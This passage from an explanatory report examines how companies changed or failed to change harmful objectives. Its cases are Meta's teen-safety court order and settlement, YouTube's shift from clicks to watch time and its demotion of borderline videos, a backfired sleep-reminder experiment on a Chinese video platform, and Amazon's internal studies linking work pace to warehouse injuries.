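His third objection was that Meta's rivals use the same features and were not before the court. Restricting Meta alone could damage it and send teenagers elsewhere. He thought infinite scroll and autoplay were matters for legislatures and regulators, who can set rules for a whole industry.

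European regulators have addressed ranking more directly. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024, partly over designs that may encourage addictive use. In February 2026, two years after opening the TikTok case, it reached a preliminary finding that the app's design broke the law, citing its personalised recommender system as well as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The finding didn't oblige TikTok to change anything, and the company could contest it or offer commitments before a final decision.

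### The settlement with the states

Twenty days after the New Mexico order, Meta settled the case the group of states had brought in 2023. The trial had started in Oakland on 18 August. According to PBS, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying the evening before the settlement and defended the company's record on child safety. Settlement talks had lasted more than two years, so the trial probably affected the timing of the settlement more than its terms.

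The California Attorney General's office gives the main terms in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Several resemble terms in the New Mexico order, and some go further.

| | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for teenagers | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | No notifications from 10pm to 7am | The same, and a default block on the apps from midnight to 6am |
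| School day | No notifications from 8am to 3pm | The same |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden |
| Feed | No change to the algorithms | A non-personalised feed as an option |
| Oversight | Reports from Meta twice a year | An independent auditor |
| Money | $567 million, on top of the jury's $375 million | Up to $17 billion over ten years |

The two-hour daily limit covers Facebook and Instagram together, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. It allows 60 hours over a 30-day month, a third less than New Mexico's cap. Parents can remove the two-hour limit, but Biedscheid's order does not let them remove New Mexico's cap.

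None of the terms that the California Attorney General's office or AEI lists changes what the default feed is ranked for. The time limit, the night block and the notification rules reduce the hours when the software can act, but within those hours another ten minutes of scrolling can still count as a success. Meta must also maintain and improve its existing content protections for teenagers, which it can do without changing how much weight the ranking gives to engagement.

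The optional feed is the only listed term that replaces the objective for anyone. It shows posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by predicted engagement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) points out that parents can make it the default for their own child. Parents can also require autoplay to be off. For families that choose the chronological feed, the effect on the feed is as large as if Meta had corrected the objective. Everyone else keeps the ranked feed. The option's overall effect will depend on how many parents use it and whether their children like the result.

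Free-speech law does not fully explain why the settlement does not change the default ranking. A company can agree to restrictions on its own products that a court might have no power to impose, and Facebook had stopped counting predicted comments on political posts without a court order. Meta could have promised something similar for teenagers. The motion that the states and Meta filed together does not show whether the states asked for this or how Meta answered.

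In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the state attorneys general and Meta called the agreement fair and the relief substantial. They told the court that lawyers and technical experts had worked on the agreement and that it directly addressed the alleged violations. Meta did not admit those violations, disputed the states' claims, and maintained that its actions were "reasonable and lawful at all times". In its announcement, Meta (2026) presented the agreement as a continuation of its long-standing efforts to support parents and teenagers.

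The main argument of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was speed. He said Meta would make the changes within months and families would have enforceable protections without more waiting. The New Mexico case supports him. Meta vowed to appeal Biedscheid's order (Swift and Yuan, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million*), and the order's five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The states could have pursued a stronger remedy at trial, but they might then have spent years defending it.

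The parties reached an agreement quickly, but nobody had to prove that its terms would work. A judge reviewing a settlement asks whether it is fair, reasonable and lawful, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved this one the day the parties filed it, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). The auditor may supply some of the missing evidence. Meta must give the auditor extensive access to information, and the auditor can take concerns to the attorneys general. Biedscheid had refused New Mexico's request for a monitor because the state was too vague about what the monitor would measure.

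The payments give Meta little direct reason to change its ranking, because nothing in the published outline ties the sum to how long teenagers spend on the apps or how they feel afterwards. A charge for each hour of night-time use would work like a negative weight on the company as a whole, whereas a fixed sum stays the same whatever the feed does. Roughly 30% of the settlement money is due only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make payments of their own, so about $12 billion is certain. If they agree to similar terms, the daily limit for teenagers also falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. These conditions address Biedscheid's worry about competitors.

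New Mexico's $567 million is also a fixed sum. Biedscheid set aside $420 million for treatment and most of the rest for screening and prevention. He cut the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years and reduced the amount to reflect Meta's share of the market. *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) reported that the company's shares fell half a percent.

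### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Limits on a recommender can have unexpected results because the software keeps learning from what users do. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform had more than 400 million daily users. To reduce unhealthy late-night viewing, it recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

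The platform ranked videos by the usual weighted score, and during the campaign it added a bonus for the reminder videos:

score = usual score + b

The bonus *b* applied only between 1am and 5am, to a randomly chosen 10% of users, and stopped once a user had received one reminder. The other 90% kept the normal ranking. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from each group. About 18.5% of the bonus group received at least one reminder, compared with 2.3% of the normal-ranking group.

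The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. Before the campaign, the software had underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and gathered little evidence that could correct the estimate. The reminders showed these users famous faces at 2am. When users responded well, the software had new data and went on to recommend more celebrity entertainment. This corrected a mistake as measured by the software's usual score, but that score had no term for the campaign's purpose, which was to get people to put their phones down.

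Because the platform assigned users at random, there is little doubt that the campaign raised use, but the reason is less certain. Some viewers may simply have enjoyed the celebrities and stayed on for a while, without any influence from the algorithm. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted and Luo and colleagues found a larger share of related content in people's feeds afterwards. The platform kept the size of *b* secret from them.

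The bonus changed the ranking score but did not correct the objective, because it promoted one set of videos and left the reward for late-night viewing in place. The campaign's organisers saw a large difference between a successful reminder and an entertaining one, but the reward still favoured the entertaining one.

The New Mexico order also relies partly on messages. For new teenage users' first 30 days, Meta must show them a daily information screen on subjects such as avoiding problematic use. These screens are less likely to backfire if Meta keeps them separate from the recommender and does not use people's responses to rank their feeds, but Biedscheid set no rule about that.

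A time limit is much harder for the software to get around than a message, since it can't keep a teenager on the app for a third hour once the app has locked them out. But the software can still learn to get teenagers who currently use the app for less than two hours to stay longer. The Chinese experiment did not test a hard limit, so we can't tell from it whether this would happen. An auditor could find out by measuring total use for weeks after Meta's limits take effect. Luo and colleagues discovered that the sleep campaign had failed only because they measured total use and kept measuring for weeks after it ended. If they had only counted the reminders delivered, the campaign would have looked like a success.

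A time limit may well reduce the heaviest users' time on a platform more than a change of ranking would. The chronological feed that Facebook tested in 2020 cut time on the site by 20%. Under a two-hour limit, a teenager who spends 290 minutes a day on Facebook would lose 170 minutes, or 59%. A teenager who spends 90 minutes a day would lose time only if some of it fell during the night block, and would still see the same ranked feed.

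The limits also apply only to people whom Meta identifies as under 18. Many of the changes in New Mexico depend on strong age checks, as PBS reported, and federal privacy law restricts the data Meta can collect from younger children. Biedscheid called the age measures he ordered "far from ideal or sufficient". A fourteen-year-old whom Meta takes for an adult gets no time limit or night block, but a change to the ranking formula for all users would still reach them.

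## Internal evidence as the trigger at YouTube

At least twice, in 2012 and 2017, YouTube changed what its recommendation software is rewarded for without a court order. Both times its engineers were responding to a problem they had noticed themselves. In January 2019 YouTube began to recommend fewer conspiracy theories and other "borderline" videos, after about two years of bad press and trouble with advertisers.

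A company usually has some internal evidence of a problem by the time it acts, so that evidence counts as the trigger only if the change addresses what it showed and the timing fits, which is the harder test to meet. If managers have had the same data for two years and act only after advertisers leave, the loss of advertisers better explains the timing, though the data may explain what they changed.

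### From clicks to watch time

In early 2011 Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations. The software was choosing videos to get as many clicks as possible, and machine learning had increased the number of views. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, this felt like a success until Goodrow's team studied how people behaved and found that many were hopping quickly between videos instead of watching long ones to the end.

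Part of the problem was clickbait. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a later post for YouTube, Goodrow gives the example of someone who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about it.

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose watch time as the goal, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post that draws on John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. YouTube made the switch in March 2012, telling creators in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) that clicks would still count but time watched would matter more. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change and later applied it to search results, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

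The correction therefore took about six months from Goodrow's email, or about a year if his team saw the problem as soon as he arrived. Most of this history comes from Goodrow and his employer, who have an interest in presenting it favorably. But YouTube gave the same explanation at the time, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It admitted that ranking by views had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave cleavage thumbnails as an example. None of these accounts mentions pressure from advertisers, regulators or the press, so internal evidence is a convincing explanation for what triggered the correction.

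Goodrow's data showed that the old objective was bad for YouTube as well as for its viewers, so although managers had to accept an alarming drop in views, they did not have to choose between safety and growth. Total viewing time rose immediately, and YouTube told creators that longer viewing would bring them more revenue.

### A billion hours a day

In autumn 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the 2012 level. The Information reported that employees were to put this target above every other measure, including revenue. YouTube reached it in October 2016 and celebrated the milestone the following February (YouTube, 2017).

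Watch time was now both the company-wide goal and the leading term in the ranking, which made it hard for an engineer to challenge. Paul Covington helped design the neural network that YouTube introduced for recommendations in 2015. When asked at a conference how engineers decide what to aim for, he answered, "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric," meaning the separate division that manages the product.

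Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal in February 2026 at the Los Angeles trial, which ended in a verdict that YouTube has appealed (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*). He told jurors that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" (The Star, 2026, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*). That may be true of the current system, but in 2012 YouTube told creators that it was optimising for how much a video contributed to a longer viewing session.

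### How survey answers become a score

Watch time doesn't measure whether people enjoyed or regretted an evening of videos. Jim McFadden, a software engineer at YouTube, noticed this after watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was very good, but YouTube's data didn't record how much he had liked it. He worried that many people felt they had wasted their evenings on sports highlights and make-up tutorials.

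YouTube's solution was to survey viewers, but accounts disagree about when it began to use their answers. vidIQ's *YouTube Algorithm Guide* dates the emphasis on satisfaction to 2015, while *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) cites a YouTube spokeswoman who gave the date as 2016. Reuters' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017), based on interviews with McFadden and Goodrow, reported that the survey-based measure arrived in January 2017. January 2017 is the safest date because it refers to one specific feature. The earlier dates may include likes, dislikes and shares, which YouTube also counts as signs of satisfaction.

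Only a minority of viewers answer surveys, and even they rate few of the videos they watch. YouTube fills the gaps in several steps:

1. It asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars.
2. It counts the time spent on a video as "valued watch time" only if the viewer gave it four or five stars.
3. It trains a machine-learning model on the answers, so that the model can predict how any viewer would rate any video.
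4. It keeps some answers out of the training and checks the model's predictions against them.

YouTube has not published how it combines the predicted rating with everything else it knows. The simplest version would be:

expected valued watch time = predicted minutes watched × predicted chance of four or five stars

Suppose the software predicts that someone will watch 12 minutes of a celebrity gossip compilation, with a 25% chance of rating it highly, and 6 minutes of a language lesson, with a 70% chance. The compilation has more predicted watch time, but the lesson has more valued watch time, 4.2 minutes to 3, even though nobody has asked this viewer about either video.

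The held-back answers can test how well the model predicts ratings, but not whether a high rating means a video is good for anyone. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher quoted by Bergen and Shaw, pointed out that people who choose extremist channels tend to like them. Critics accused one channel of promoting white supremacy, and its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. YouTube's executives knew of this limitation. If a viewer called a video about a faked moon landing one of the best of the week, the software would recommend it more widely. "People will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things," Goodrow said in the interview, which Arab News also carried.

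YouTube's survey change at least partly corrected the objective for wasted time, two months before advertisers began to boycott the site. Internal observation again looks like the trigger, but there is no clear date when YouTube knew of the problem, because McFadden had noticed a lack of data. Satisfaction did not replace watch time. In November 2017, Reuters still described maximising viewing time as YouTube's chief goal, and Mozilla cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers in which the algorithm balances engagement against satisfaction.

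### The warnings about borderline videos

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The videos would stay on the site. The change would start in the United States and affect less than 1% of YouTube's content.

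Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, had proposed almost the same thing before he left in 2016. He suggested that YouTube keep videos that were "close to the line" but stop recommending them. The head of YouTube policy turned the proposal down. This account comes from Bloomberg's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (2019), which the Daily Herald reprinted in full.

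Bloomberg's reporters spoke to more than 20 current and recent employees, who described other warnings:

- Three days after the 2016 US election, an employee told a staff meeting that publishers such as Breitbart and Infowars dominated the most-watched election videos.
- In early 2018 an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement rivalled that of music, sports and gaming.
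- After a video that called survivors of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" went viral in February 2018, policy staff proposed limiting the trending page to vetted news sources. Management refused.

Employees said that managers feared a loss of engagement. YouTube disputed this, and a spokeswoman said the company had spent the previous two years focused on its content problems. Someone familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing the alt-right experiment. Most of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and unlike in the case of Facebook's reaction weights, there is no archive of leaked documents to check their accounts against. Zunger's account is stronger because he gave his name, and YouTube later adopted much the same policy.

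Pressure from outside grew over the same period:

| Date | What YouTube changed | Outside pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Ranked videos more by watch time than by clicks | None reported |
| 2015 | Demoted tabloid-style videos | None reported |
| January 2017 | Added survey answers to the ranking | The advertiser boycott had not begun |
| November 2017 | Cut thousands of channels off from advertising or from the site | Advertiser boycott since March; press coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children |
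| July 2018 | Began featuring established outlets in its news sections | Criticism over the Parkland video |
| January 2019 | Began demoting borderline videos | The boycott, and reports on where recommendations led |

Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer on YouTube's recommendations who left Google in 2013, was one of the most persistent critics. He created AlgoTransparency, a tool that WBUR (2019) suggested to listeners who wanted to know what YouTube was recommending. Tubefilter (2018) reported that in November 2018 he drew attention to interviews from a flat-earth convention, where many people said that recommended videos had helped introduce them to the theory. These interviews cannot show how common the experience was, because they leave out everyone who saw such a video and ignored it.

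Kelleher (2019), in *Up Next*, noted that YouTube made its announcement a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation of the site's recommendations. The investigation may have affected the announcement's timing, but it is unlikely to have prompted the policy, because YouTube had to recruit people to judge videos and train software on their judgements, which takes longer than a day. Earlier coverage is more likely to have done so, and MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019) also mentions reporting by *The Atlantic*. By October 2017, criticism of "filter bubbles" had already reached Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to two of Bloomberg's sources, he rejected a YouTube plan to pay creators according to engagement, partly because he thought it might make the problem worse.

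Unlike the change to watch time, the 2019 change fails the timing test. YouTube had the idea and some of the evidence by 2016 but acted only after the boycott and the press reports. Goodrow later wrote that surveys showed most viewers did not want borderline recommendations, but he did not say when the surveys were done. Unless they were new in 2018, the surveys do not explain why YouTube waited. In 2017 Chaslot predicted that YouTube would not act until public outcry grew severe or its methods began to reduce watch time.

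The best date for when YouTube knew of the problem is November 2017, when executives acknowledged to Reuters that satisfied viewers could spread a moon-landing hoax. The new policy came 14 months later. Counting from the 2016 staff meeting gives 26 months, but the employee there had described what people watched, which does not show that recommendations led them to it.

YouTube may also have put off learning about the problem. A former executive told Bloomberg that company lawyers advised employees outside the moderation team not to go looking for questionable videos, because knowing about them would weaken YouTube's legal position. If that is right, measuring the delay from the date a company learned of a problem makes the company look faster the less it investigates.

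The January 2019 policy is also better described as a constraint than a correction. Human evaluators rate a sample of videos, software learns to imitate their ratings, and YouTube demotes the videos that the software classes as borderline. Goodrow explained that the demotion can overrule signals such as watch time and survey answers. Those signals still reward a popular conspiracy video that the software misses. If YouTube instead subtracts the borderline rating within the ranking formula, the change would count as a correction, but the company has not said which method it uses.

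### What fell by 70%

In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that US views of borderline content from recommendations had dropped by more than half. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported the better-known figure, a 70% average drop in watch time, after more than 30 changes. It compared watch time over 28 days in September and October with the level in January, when the work began.

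The figure covers only the United States and only recommendations from channels that the viewer did not subscribe to. It leaves out viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. YouTube said borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, less than meditation videos did. But people watched a billion hours a day on the site, and even half a percent of that is five million hours.

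### What outside audits found

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked YouTube's claims from outside the company. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They trained a classifier to recognise conspiracy videos from their transcripts, descriptions and comments. On a test set, a human rater judged 78% of the videos it flagged to be conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the videos the rater judged conspiratorial.

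Faddoul and colleagues studied more than 8 million recommendations and estimated that the share of conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and fell to 3% by early June 2019. Part of the fall then reversed. When they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share at the end of the study was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced its policy. This is compatible with YouTube's 70% figure, which measured watch time rather than recommendations. But the peak came shortly before YouTube's January baseline, so some of the drop might have happened without the policy.

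The audit has two important limits. The software was not logged in, so it received no recommendations based on a person's viewing history. The audit also recorded only what YouTube recommended, which people may not have watched.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed both problems. They had the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and picked 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would treat them as the same person. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, by taking the top suggestion beside each video, a random one beside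 it, or a random one from the homepage. The difference gives an estimate of the viewer's own contribution:

preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

For all three ways of following recommendations, people chose videos that were more partisan than those YouTube would have given them. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

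This is good evidence that recommendations were not pushing viewers to extremes in 2021 and 2022, but weaker evidence about where viewers' preferences came from. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also reviewed earlier work. Some audits had found that blindly following recommendations led to ideologically biased videos. But studies of real people's viewing over many months found that they did not watch more radical content over time or as a session got longer, and no study supported the most alarming early accounts of radicalisation.

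Another study from after the 2019 change, by Chen and colleagues, found that YouTube recommended harmful channels mainly to people who already subscribed to them. Ballard (2023), in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, concludes from this that YouTube may now promote such videos to the people most likely to believe them. The 70% figure does not measure this, because it excludes recommendations from channels people subscribe to.

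### What a smaller harm does to the delay

If recommendations never drew many people to extremes, that harm has no onset date from which to measure a delay. The audits do not rule out a more modest harm, in which YouTube recommended false videos to people who had come for the news. That was happening in late 2018, when Faddoul and colleagues classed almost a tenth of the recommendations from news channels as conspiratorial. The 14-month delay applies to this second harm.

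If a problem is less serious, each month of delay does less harm, though the delay is no shorter. Waiting is also easier to defend, since a company that is unsure how serious a problem is may reasonably study it before changing the recommendations of over a billion people. That defence is weaker if managers turned Zunger down because they were concerned about engagement, as employees told Bloomberg, rather than because they doubted the harm.

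The later audits cannot show how large the harm was before 2019. Little sign of radicalisation in 2021 could mean that the problem had always been small or that YouTube's changes had worked. YouTube's records of what it recommended before 2019, and what people did next, could help to separate the two explanations, but the company was not releasing recommendation data for individual videos when Reuters reported on the satisfaction surveys.

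## Known injuries and unchanged quotas in Amazon's warehouses

In 2020 a research team at Amazon linked warehouse injuries to the speed of the work and to the way the company disciplined slow workers. The team asked senior managers to keep that discipline suspended, but the managers refused. In about 2021 another team calculated how many items a worker could pick in a shift before the risk to the lower back became too high, but Amazon did not adopt the limit.

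Most of what outsiders know about the two studies comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by the majority staff under chairman Bernie Sanders. Amazon gave the committee only eight internal documents about speed and injuries, so parts of the history are missing.

Amazon rejects the first team's findings, which makes it harder to say when the company knew of the harm. A company could be counted as knowing of a harm once its researchers report it, or only once its managers accept the report. Under the second test, a company could avoid ever being counted as knowing by rejecting every study. The first test is better, as long as the evidence was good enough to act on at the time.

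### How Amazon sets the pace

Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. Workers and internal documents describe three measures of speed for people whose workstations have computers:

| Measure | What it counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Items handled per hour | Up to 350 for putting items into storage, 450 for picking them out, 600 for sealing small packages |
| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | 7 or 13 seconds, depending on the job |
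| Idle time and "time off task" | Minutes with no recorded work | A written warning for 34 unexplained minutes |

A rate of 600 packages an hour leaves six seconds for each one. Over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, that comes to 5,400 packages.

Amazon's software compares each worker with others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may receive a write-up. Repeated write-ups lead to dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that this is rare. In 2020 the software flagged workers in the slowest 5% only if they worked at half the expected rate or less, and it is unclear whether that condition still applies.

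Amazon defends its expectations as reasonable because it bases them on what the team at each site is achieving that week, adjusted for the season and other factors. Since most of the team has already shown it can meet them, this is a good answer to the charge that the targets are impossible, but a pace that most people can manage for a week may still injure some of them over a year. The targets also have no upper limit. If everyone in a building works 10% faster to stay out of the bottom 5%, there is still a bottom 5%, and the expected pace rises.

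Amazon's rules on idle time are stricter than they sound. In December 2023, a worker at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, had 48 minutes of unexplained idle time, which the worker told a manager was for several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon has relaxed one of these rules. In November 2020 it told members of Congress that it counted time off task after five minutes without a scan. By June 2024 it was logging time off task only for workers with more than an hour of unexplained idle time in a shift. The change gives workers more room to pause but doesn't lower the number of items expected per hour, and managers can still issue warnings under the separate measure of idle time.

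### How speed injures workers

More than half of the injuries Amazon records are musculoskeletal disorders, which affect muscles, tendons, joints, nerves or spinal discs. They include back strains, torn shoulder tendons and carpal tunnel syndrome. The risk depends on the worker's posture, the force of each movement, how many times the worker repeats it and how long the work lasts. A faster work rate increases the number of repetitions and shortens the pauses between them.

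Amazon's own ergonomics procedure includes a chart that rates an injury as "very likely" when a worker makes the same movement frequently and for much of the shift. Workers described jobs of this kind to the committee, and one man said he turned his neck 1,600 to 2,000 times a day.

Amazon's work rates also conflict with its safety rules. The company tells workers to fetch a step stool for high shelves and to lift heavy items in pairs, but both take time. Several workers said they skipped the stool because fetching it would hurt their rate or count as time off task. Workers' screens show a running count for the rates but not for the safety rules.

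### Project Soteria and the pandemic pause

At the start of the pandemic, injuries in Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why. In March 2020 it had stopped monitoring work rates, suspended automatic write-ups for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid leave until May. These changes created a natural experiment, since no researcher had arranged them.

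The Soteria team analysed 28 weeks of records on about 423,000 employees. It used 42 variables, including staffing, customer demand, the weight people lifted and the write-ups they received, to estimate what had contributed to the fall. Its main findings were:

- Suspending the write-ups for speed reduced injuries.
- At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed.
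- For an average full-time employee, each additional 15 hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of reporting an injury by 15%.
- The number of items a worker handled per hour was among the factors most strongly correlated with injury.

The team suggested that write-ups raise the risk because people fear losing their jobs. But a worker whose back already hurts may slow down, receive a write-up and only then report the injury, which would produce the same pattern. The pandemic also changed many things within a few weeks, so it is hard to isolate any one policy's effect. Austin Nichols, who later reviewed the project for Amazon, testified that it had not properly controlled for other influences, and he did not accept that suspending the write-ups had caused the drop.

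Soteria's evidence was only suggestive, but it justified at least a longer trial. The team asked to keep the write-ups suspended while it continued its research, and to test more generous leave at some sites. Senior managers refused both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, the managers wanted narrower proposals that would make the work safer without slowing it down or delaying deliveries.

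The team then worked on a different problem:

maximise items handled per hour, while keeping the likelihood of injury below a set threshold

The project had set out to reduce injuries, but the team was now looking for how far the pace of work could rise without causing more of them. It calculated that pickers could increase their rate from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries, but only if Amazon filled every post, increased unpaid leave more than sixfold and issued far more write-ups. The last condition seems to conflict with the team's own finding that write-ups raise the risk of injury. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted this plan.

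Amazon brought back write-ups for slow work in October 2020, at first for the slowest 3%, as the team had proposed in August. It later returned to 5%. Suspending the write-ups had partly corrected the objective by removing a penalty for working at a safer pace. Amazon had suspended them because of the pandemic, and it brought them back after its own researchers had reported that the suspension reduced injuries.

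Amazon's yearly injury rate fits the team's account. It fell from 9.0 per 100 full-time workers in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020, then rose to 7.6 in 2021, the first full year after the write-ups returned. Other pandemic policies had ended by then too, so this is weak evidence on its own.

In spring 2021 the Soteria team tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another task, and their musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Their average picking rate initially dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. Amazon has since said publicly that it uses some job rotation, though the committee could not connect this to the trial.

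### The team that blamed frailty

In 2022 the Soteria team again found a link between speed and injuries, this time in warehouses where robots bring shelves to the workers. It proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf arrived. Heather MacDougall, then Amazon's vice president for workplace health and safety, had already asked Core AI, a team of economists, engineers and scientists, to audit the project. Core AI then did its own analysis of Soteria's data.

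Core AI found no statistically significant causal effect of speed on injuries. Faster workers had fewer injuries, and those averaging 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those averaging 100. The team suggested that slower workers tended to have more "frailty", which it defined as an intrinsic likelihood of injury.

The committee treated this as blaming the injured. Statisticians use "frailty" for differences in risk that they cannot observe directly, so the word is less insulting than it sounds. Such differences surely exist, but they weaken Amazon's case. If frail workers are slower, comparing fast workers with slow ones hides some of the harm that speed does, because the fast workers have a lower underlying risk. Amazon needed to know how often the same worker is injured when working faster.

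Core AI could not test this because its data did not let it follow a worker over time. It acknowledged that some people might have been slow because they were already hurt. It also noted that high targets might make people rush and get injured. But it had figures only for the rates workers achieved, not for the rates Amazon expected, which are the part of the system that Amazon controls.

Core AI recommended halting the trial of slower robots, and Amazon agreed. For workers in their first six months, the company instead tried holding short safety meetings every two weeks, up from every four. It concluded that this reduced their recorded musculoskeletal disorders.

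The audit may explain why Amazon rejected the slower robots in 2022. It can't explain the earlier decision in 2020, which managers justified by citing productivity and delivery times. The audit also didn't assess Soteria's proposals on write-ups and leave.

### Project Elderwand's limit

Project Elderwand studied only pickers in warehouses with robots. The team estimated how much compression builds up in the lower back over a shift and set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after subtracting an hour of breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and at some sites they exceeded 3,000.

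The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%, but this figure is probably less reliable than it looks. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a cut of 19.1%, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. It also reported that each additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. On that basis, removing 458 picks would lower the risk by only 3% or 4%. Both estimates imply that the limit would reduce injuries, but by very different amounts.

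To enforce the limit, the team proposed adapting software that already showed workers an hourly suggestion to stretch or breathe for 30 seconds. Anyone working too fast would stop receiving tasks until they had taken a break. The team warned of a "huge operational impact" if Amazon introduced this at 25 sites at once, and proposed a small preliminary trial. It planned to judge the trial by the disruption to operations and any harm to workers' or customers' experience. It acknowledged that the sample would be too small to show an effect on injuries.

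In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon described Elderwand as a test of whether forced breaks slowed the work and affected musculoskeletal disorders, and said that the intervention proved ineffective. An Amazon witness in Washington State had said more specifically that the software could not enforce the limit because of the way it sampled people's work. If so, the trial did not show whether 1,940 picks would be safer than 2,398, because the tool did not hold workers to the lower number. Amazon could instead have lowered the expected rate without new software.

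Elderwand is, in one respect, better evidence of what Amazon knew than Soteria. It started from a physical explanation of the injury rather than a correlation across a workforce, and Core AI's audit did not cover Elderwand.

### Amazon's case

Amazon argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as its deliveries got faster. Between 2019 and 2023 it sped up its deliveries, while its US rate of recordable injuries, those needing more than first aid, fell 28%. Injuries that kept people off work fell 75%. Amazon says deliveries got faster because it stored products closer to customers and cut the number of steps on the way, not because it pushed people harder.

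That explanation is plausible, but it undermines the inference, because if deliveries got faster without anyone working faster, the trend cannot show whether working faster is dangerous. Using 2019 as the baseline also makes the company's improvement look larger, because that year had the highest rate of the seven the committee examined. The rate in 2023 was only about 10% lower than in 2017.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All large US warehouses, including Amazon's |
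|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

The figures are recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers. Amazon prefers to compare itself with large warehouses because its own buildings in this category have 1,400 employees on average. But it employs nearly 80% of the people who work in large warehouses, so the comparison is largely with itself. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, calculated that the rate at other companies' large warehouses was 3.8 (The Nation, 2024). Amazon objected that competitors report injuries under different codes.

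Amazon's win in Washington State is a better argument in its favour. State inspectors had cited the company four times in 2021 and 2022. According to *In Denial* (2023), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, inspectors called one violation "willful" because Amazon knew of the hazards and was making no effort to correct them. After six weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria's flaws, a judge threw out the citations in July 2024, ruling that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal.

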